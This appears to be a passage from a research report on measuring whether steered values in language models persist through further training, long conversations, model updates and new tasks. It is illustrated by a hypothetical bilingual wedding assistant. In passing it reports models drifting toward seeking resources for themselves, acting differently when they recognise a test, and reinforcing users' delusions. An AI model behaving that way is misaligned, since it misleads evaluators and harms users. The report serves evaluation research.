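Replay, which mixes earlier training examples into the new data, prevented most of the damage. With 3,000 of the original safety examples added to the chemistry samples, harmful requests again succeeded only about 2% of the time, and most of the loss in value scores disappeared. The replayed examples made up less than 5% of the mixture. Because they taught the same principles again, this is evidence that a value can be maintained with few examples, not that it would have lasted without them. A company that trains its assistant to respect tradition should keep the training examples for replay.

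### Compassion after ordinary instruction training

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a value that ordinary training rarely covers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. Both copies then received general instruction training unrelated to animals. A judge model scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

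| General examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents lost 29 points after the first 2,500 general examples, and by 5,000 its advantage over the other model was gone. Part of the gap closed because the other model gained 11 points over the same 5,000 examples, probably by getting better at answering questions. Both models had learned compassion, so their equal scores don't show that the compassion had disappeared.

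A better baseline is a model that received the same training without the compassion data. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The first model showed more compassion toward people both before and after general instruction training, so at least part of the effect survived that training.

They note that their results conflict with work by Tice and colleagues, who found that values from midtraining survived fine-tuning. They suggest that the order of training may explain this, because they added documents to a model that had already received instruction training, while Tice and colleagues started with a base model. But order can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments that started with a base model.

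### Does the subject of later training matter?

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave a similar compassion-trained model further training in either general helpfulness or coding. They used supervised fine-tuning in one comparison and reinforcement learning in the other. The scores are for 30 English questions about animals.

| Later training | Examples | Compassion score |
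|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on coding | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 1,500 | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 1,500 | 15.4% |

Helpfulness training lowered the score more than coding training did with both methods. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training changes parts of the model that also represent compassion, though they didn't measure this. Reinforcement learning on coding still cut the score in half. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the difference between their results may not come only from the subject of the training.

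The model fine-tuned on helpfulness may have become worse at answering questions in general. Its score fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, which test whether a model expresses concern only for things that could plausibly have feelings. To separate a loss of compassion from a loss of ability, the researchers would need to give the same later training to a copy of Llama that had not been trained on the compassion documents.

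The evidence on wider moral reasoning is also weak. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in one run on the 67 English questions of a second benchmark, but the gap was only 2.8 points in another run.

### What the three training experiments have in common

The early values kept their lead through 60,000 chemistry samples, while 2,500 general examples removed much of the gain from the animal documents. The difference may be due to when the model learned the values, but it may also be due to the amount of text, since the early values had around 500 times as much. The reflections contained about 2.7 billion tokens and the animal documents about 5 million.

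Minder and colleagues compared early and late training with the same reflections. However, the models that saw the reflections only in midtraining hardly expressed the intended values to begin with, so the comparison is more informative about whether training instils the values than about whether they last.

Training on an unrelated subject can also weaken a model's values. Chemistry training weakened values relating to moral dilemmas, although fine-tuning on coding did not weaken values relating to animals. The chemistry dataset was 12 times as large, which may explain the difference. It is safest to assume that any substantial training can weaken a value unless the new data reinforces it.

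### Changes that reasoning can hide

A model's answers may not show that further training has changed it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. As that share grew, Llama 3.1 8B shifted toward undesirable behaviour such as seeking extra resources for itself.

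By contrast, Qwen3.5 9B, which reasons before it answers, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. But when Kaplan turned reasoning off without changing the weights, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

This experiment tested safety, and the results might be different for respect for tradition. Still, a company that tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money would be running an untested configuration. It should also score each value separately, because in a preliminary run the average over seven traits didn't change even though two of them had clearly shifted.

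### The same weights in a new setting

A model's values can change without any training when its task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options. The models made each choice either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or vlog script.

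One set of choices compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture or was more democratic. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons between two settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested smaller changes:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
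| The sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of comparisons would reach significance by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had little. The researchers also say that the task matters more than the order of the options, but their experiment didn't measure this. They presented every pair in both orders and excluded inconsistent choices, about a fifth of the trials, from this analysis.

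The other set of choices covered 50 outcomes, such as saving lives in different regions, receiving money or preventing an AI system's shutdown. The rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of tasks. The correlation can stay high despite these moves because extreme outcomes such as nuclear war stay in place while outcomes close together swap positions.

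Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise accounts for some of this difference, since the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate is the same in every setting.

Asking the models questions without a task didn't give a neutral result either. On subjective traits, all five models favoured countries in the Global North more than usual when they had no task, and countries in the Global South more than usual when they wrote a vlog script. A value test made up of bare questions therefore measures just another setting, which may differ from the one where people use the model.

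The researchers found that the models' baseline changes, but they didn't steer the models, so we don't know whether steering would last through that change. They also didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its predictions of what readers expect. If the bride asks for a funny speech for her friends, a lighter treatment of tradition may be right. Before it offers speeches, the company should decide what respect for tradition means in a speech and compare steered speeches with unsteered ones.

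### Values across versions of one product

Few studies track the values of a deployed product over time. Kaplan reviews several, including one by Naser that traced moral values across versions of 14 models, and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. A judge model scored each answer that took a position on a scale from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most supportive). Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, so it adapted to both. Grok 4.3 still leaned toward conservative users' views, but its averages with liberal users were between 3.9 and 4.7.

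This change barely shows in the overall average, which moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 when each refusal was counted as a neutral 5. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in October 2025, using 14 conversations about conspiracies, delusions and similar topics, and compared the results with an August test under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, the balance was reversed. ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times, so a change in the testing procedure is a less likely explanation.

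A model's behaviour can also depend on how people access it. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat interface. The company should therefore test its assistant in the application that the bride will use.

Successive versions of a model don't always change in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models handle politically opposed requests. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people toward some extreme acts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. *The Moving Target* found that trust-related scores changed between successive generations of open models by well over its estimate of chance variation. *Do LLMs Have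 Values?* (2026) also found shifts in the values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families.

These studies show that the baseline can change between versions. They don't apply the same steering to both versions, so they can't show whether an instruction to favour tradition would work equally well after an update.

### When to repeat a value test

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates or replaces the model | The assistant with and without steering, after rebuilding any steering vector |
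| The company fine-tunes the model | Each value separately, with reasoning on and off |
| The company edits the system prompt | The first replies, then long conversations |
| The assistant gets a new task or audience | Steered and unsteered replies in the new setting |

After a model update, testing only the steered assistant can miss a change in the instruction's effect. Suppose the old version scored −2 for tradition without the instruction and +4 with it, while the new version scores +1 without it and +4 with it. The bride would get equally traditional advice from both, but the effect of the instruction has fallen from 6 points to 3. The company might not notice until she objects to the advice and the weaker instruction stops working.

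The company should save its test conversations and replies, not just the scores, because it may not be able to run the old version again. Where possible, it should choose a fixed version of the model. If the provider can change the model without changing its name, the company should regularly repeat a small set of tests, since it may never hear about an update.

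## Putting together a test that can detect failure

The company needs one test, run before launch and after each update, that covers long conversations, users who disagree, stored notes and a second language. If the company uses a system prompt to steer its wedding assistant toward tradition in English and Turkish, the test has to show whether the steering lasts in both languages and how large a failure it could have missed.

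### Deciding what counts as failure

The company should first write down what the target value means in practice and who may change it. For example, advice about a ceremony should start from the family's own custom and explain what the couple would lose by leaving it out. Bilingual people who know the customs should agree on the wording in both languages.

The company then needs one threshold for the average effect and another for individual conversations. Let S(t) be the average score for tradition at turn t with steering, and B(t) the average without it. The share of the starting effect that is left is

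R(t) = (S(t) − B(t)) / (S(1) − B(1))

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1. At the first turn they are 0.80 with steering and 0.50 without, and at turn 30 they are 0.62 and 0.56. The effect shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, so 20% of it is left. A tester who looked only at the steered score would see a fall of less than a quarter. The average effect and net drift that Liscio and colleagues report don't subtract the baseline either, so R(t) provides information that they don't.

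Because R(t) is a ratio, it becomes erratic when the starting effect is small. The company should calculate it from averages over many conversations, and only if the steering clearly worked at the start. If the rule is that at least half the effect must remain, the company can avoid dividing altogether:

(S(30) − B(30)) − 0.5 × (S(1) − B(1)) = 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09

The result is negative, so less than half is left.

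If 90% of the effect remains on average, that could mean every conversation lost a little of it or one in ten lost all of it. The company should therefore also count a conversation as a failure if its first answer gave weight to the custom and a later answer to a similar question gave it none.

### Versions, users and turns

The company runs three versions of the assistant. One has the instruction to favour tradition, one has an equally long instruction to favour independence, and one has no instruction about values. Each language then needs these sets of conversations:

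| Condition | What the user does | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Discusses caterers, seating and invitations | One for each version |
| Opposing | Argues for the value opposite to the target | Both steered versions, each with its own unsteered match |
| Memory | Has a neutral conversation that begins with a stored note favouring the opposite value | Both steered versions, each with its own unsteered match |

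The opposing user and the stored note can both shift the baseline, so each direction needs its own unsteered comparison set. That makes 11 sets per language and 22 in total. With 60 conversations of 30 turns in each set, the test has 1,320 conversations and about 40,000 replies. In each language, half the scenarios should involve a Turkish family and half an English one, so that a failure in Turkish isn't confused with a failure to understand Turkish customs.

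The company could ask its test questions at turns 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30, each time in a copy of the conversation that it then discards (dialogue conditioning). The early checks are close together because values sometimes shift by the second turn. At turn 30, it can also ask the questions in the other language, to see what happens when the bride switches languages for her mother.

The company should use its own records of conversation length to decide how many turns the test covers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used dialogues of over 100 turns, which were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. A failure at turn 100 would affect few people, though they may be the ones who rely on the assistant most.

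A judge model should score fluency separately from values at every check, and an incoherent reply should count as a separate kind of failure. If the company threw out incoherent replies and averaged the rest, steering that made most replies incoherent could still get an excellent score for tradition.

### Checking the test before trusting it

Kaplan compares a drift test to a laboratory scale, which people check both against itself and against known weights. To check his test against itself, he sampled each model twice, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 versions of two models, the two samples differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The company can do the same check by running the unsteered assistant twice.

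To get known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned models on data with a known share of harmful advice. An easier version for steering would be to take first-turn replies and secretly swap half of the steered ones for unsteered ones, which should halve the measured effect. If the test doesn't detect this drop, it wouldn't detect a real loss of the same size.

The smallest shift a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. When answers varied more, the smallest shift it could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points.

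The judge model caused only 2 to 16% of the random variation in these comparisons, so adding questions would reduce it more than using a steadier judge. But more questions can't correct a judge's consistent errors, such as treating every mention of grandparents as respect for tradition. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the steered and unsteered versions should run side by side.

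### How many conversations

If 5% of conversations fail, a test of 60 independent conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). When a tester sees no failures in n conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rate could therefore still be as high as 5% after 60 conversations without a failure, or about 1% after 300.

Comparing two failure rates takes many more conversations. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability, the company would need about 430 in each group. It makes sense to run 60 conversations in every set first, then add more where a failure would matter most.

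The average effect has its own margin of error. Suppose scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 60 conversations in each set, an estimate that 20% of the effect remains has a 95% margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points either way. With 300, the margin is about 11 points. Either result would rule out the required 50%, but only the larger test would show that any of the effect remains.

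### Why turns don't count as separate evidence

Sixty conversations with six checks each give 360 scores, but those scores aren't independent. If the quarrel with the sister throws the assistant off at turn 10, it will probably score low at turns 20 and 30 as well. For an average over n conversations with m checks each, the equivalent number of independent scores is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between scores from the same conversation. With ρ = 0.5, the 360 scores are worth about 103.

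Treating related questions as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) accounted for shared passages in a reading test and found that the standard error tripled. Translations cause the same problem. A mathematics test with 2,500 questions contained only 250 different problems, each in several languages, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The English and Turkish versions of one wedding scenario therefore belong in one group, along with all their turns. To estimate the uncertainty, the company can repeatedly draw whole scenarios at random and recalculate the result each time.

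Using the same scenarios with and without steering also makes the comparison more precise. Some wedding scenarios draw more traditional answers than others whatever the instruction, and subtracting the unsteered score for the same wedding removes much of that variation. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

Repeating the same scenario helps less than adding a new one. In one of Miller's examples, which uses yes-or-no answers, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Sixty different families are therefore better than six families with ten conversations each. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

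### Finding out when failures happen

Two assistants can have the same failure rate at turn 30 even if one fails at turn 2 and the other at turn 25. Time-to-failure analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, distinguishes them. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to nine models whose users tried to talk them out of correct answers over eight turns. The study included only conversations that began with a correct answer. The company should likewise include only conversations whose first reply expressed tradition.

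At each check, the failure risk is

h(t) = new failures / conversations still running without a failure

and the share of conversations that last beyond check t is

L(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose 100 conversations start well and 10 have failed by the first check after the opening reply. Another 20 then end because the users have what they need. By the next check, 7 of the remaining 70 have failed. The risk of failure is 10% at each check, so L is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Counting the 20 that ended early as successes would give 83%, and leaving them out entirely would give 79%.

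The calculation assumes conversations that end early would have failed at the same rate as the others. That assumption would be wrong if brides left because the advice was getting worse. Scripted conversations avoid the problem because they all run to the end.

A much larger experiment, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs, about 6% took the small reward at the first step and about 17% had taken it by the end, so roughly a third of the failures came at the first step. Impulse was the stated reason for 43% of early failures but only 16% of late ones, while fatigue was the stated reason for 20% of late ones. These explanations may not reveal the real causes, but they are a reason to analyze early and late failures separately.

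Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between consecutive user messages raised the risk of failure, while a larger total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk. The second result may partly reflect selection, since longer conversations have more time to change subject. The company could test this by inserting a sudden change of topic before randomly chosen checks.

Time-to-failure analysis stops at the first failure, so it misses any later recovery. An assistant that stops favoring tradition while discussing caterers may return to it when the bride asks about vows. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes a single drift score for whole conversations, which correlated above 0.82 with human ratings. But the score can move in only one direction as a conversation gets longer, so it can't show a recovery either. The company should keep scoring each conversation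 after its first failure.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

If the effect at turn 30 isn't significantly smaller than at turn 1, that doesn't show that the steering lasted, because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test can't detect any difference. An equivalence test requires the company to show that the difference is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand. Under the usual method, the steering passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

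The company could use this to compare the two languages. The table gives invented differences between the steering's effect in Turkish and in English at turn 30, with a margin of 0.08.

| Turkish minus English | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.06 to +0.02 | Close enough |
| −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.03 | Weaker in Turkish, but close enough |
| −0.05 | −0.14 to +0.04 | Inconclusive, so run more conversations |
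| −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.11 | Too weak in Turkish |

The result in the second row happens in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 passed, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

Researchers choose margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points out of 100, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points. For the wedding assistant, bilingual readers could compare pairs of replies with known scores and mark where the advice becomes noticeably less traditional.

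The company needs only one side of the test to show that the steering lasts, since a stronger effect at turn 30 wouldn't count as fading. The steering passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for the half-effect calculation is above zero.

A test gives weaker evidence when its margin is chosen after seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that such a margin only describes which effects the data rule out. The paper adds that changes too small for a test to exclude can still accumulate when a process repeats, which matters for stored notes. If each session weakened the steering by 0.02, every session would pass with a margin of 0.08, but ten sessions would reduce the effect by 0.2.

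The full test compares steered and unsteered versions 72 times, counting both languages, all three conditions and all six checks. Even if the steering did nothing, three or four comparisons would look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a tester might not report. The company should also name its main comparison in advance, such as the one with the opposing user at turn 30.

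### Having people check the judge

A judge model that wrongly flags 5% of good conversations would flag about 15 out of 300 even if none had failed. People should therefore read every conversation it flags and a random sample of the rest, without seeing its verdicts first. The sample should cover both English and Turkish. In Kaplan's check, he and an independent AI assistant labelled replies without seeing the classifier's labels.

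For larger tests, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labelled sample to correct the judge's failure rate. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge would report

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

at that limit. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. With TPR = 0.90, FPR = 0.05 and α = 0.10, α′ is 13.5%.

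A result just below 13.5% isn't good enough, because both the judge's error rates and its reported failure rate are only estimates. Suppose people label 100 conversations and find 20 failures, and the judge scores another 1,000. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the company can claim a failure rate below 10% only if the judge flags no more than 93 of the 1,000. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so having people label more conversations would help much more than having the judge score more.

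### Simulated users are too easy to please

The 1,320 conversations need someone or something to play the user. Conversations are easiest to compare when the user's messages are fixed, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) warns that fixed messages produce shallow, unnatural conversations. Simulated users don't behave much like people either.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent for both. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information upfront. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach without comment, whereas people would object. As a result, the agent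 succeeded more often with simulators than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, expressed more joy and tended to write far more than real users. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona averaged 2,102.

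An agreeable simulated bride can make the steering look more durable than it is, but her long messages also fill the context faster, which could make the instruction fade sooner than it would with a real bride. These errors may not cancel out, so the company should recruit people for a smaller set of conversations and check whether R(30) is similar to the simulated result. If the results differ, the company should rely on the real conversations and use the simulated ones mainly to find failures worth investigating.

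### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaplan had two judge models rate how much each of his questions looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but he says this can't rule out an effect. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

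Newer models may be more aware of tests. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to mention being tested. In response, Anthropic looked at trial use inside the company and at simulated environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

Subtracting the baseline helps only if recognising the test affects both versions equally. An assistant that recognises a test might follow its instructions more closely, which would raise the steered score but not the unsteered one. Asking the same formal question about vows at every check would make the test easier to recognise. The company should put the question inside an ordinary request, such as one for help with a running order, and vary the wording. It can then compare the steering's effect in the most and least test-like conversations.

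### What laboratories report about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or after how many turns.

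Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut undesired responses by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. A single percentage doesn't show whether reliability was still falling when the conversations ended. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes newer evaluations that simulate extended conversations.

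OpenAI also gives its models summaries of earlier safety concerns so they can recognise risks that emerge gradually. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that these summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Stored notes can preserve a safeguard as well as weaken one, but a test needs to check their accuracy separately.

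Anthropic reports results from multi-turn tests in the system cards it publishes for new models. The Claude Opus 5 card describes a new multi-turn test on election integrity, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Testing single replies isn't enough, because the results can differ from those of multi-turn tests. According to the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

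The cards also contain something close to a comparison of steered and unsteered models. In both single- and multi-turn tests, safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the programming interface without a system prompt. To calculate how much of the effect lasts, Anthropic would need to report the improvement at early and late turns of the same conversations. Whether it lasts matters because developers rely on such instructions. When Mythos 5 got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt.

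All these tests concern safety, so they don't show whether a model can be steered toward either of two acceptable values and stay there.

### Monitoring real conversations

After launch, the company can learn from real use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models and identified 3,307 values in the replies. They drew their list of values from the conversations themselves, so they could find values that a questionnaire would leave out. According to AI News' *How does AI judge?*, the system removes personal information before language models summarise the conversations and extract the values. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic system that also uses AI to find overall patterns of use while protecting privacy.

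The wedding company could use the same approach to track how often its assistant expresses tradition at different turns. It should compare early and late replies within the same conversations rather than short conversations with long ones, because a bride who writes fifty messages may have a more complicated family than one who writes three. Even within a conversation, though, the topics change as the wedding gets closer.

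Observation alone provides no baseline to correct for this. With users' consent, the company could randomly assign a small share of new conversations to an assistant without the instruction. It could then estimate S(t) and B(t) from real use, count every user who leaves early, and compare the results with those from its simulated test.
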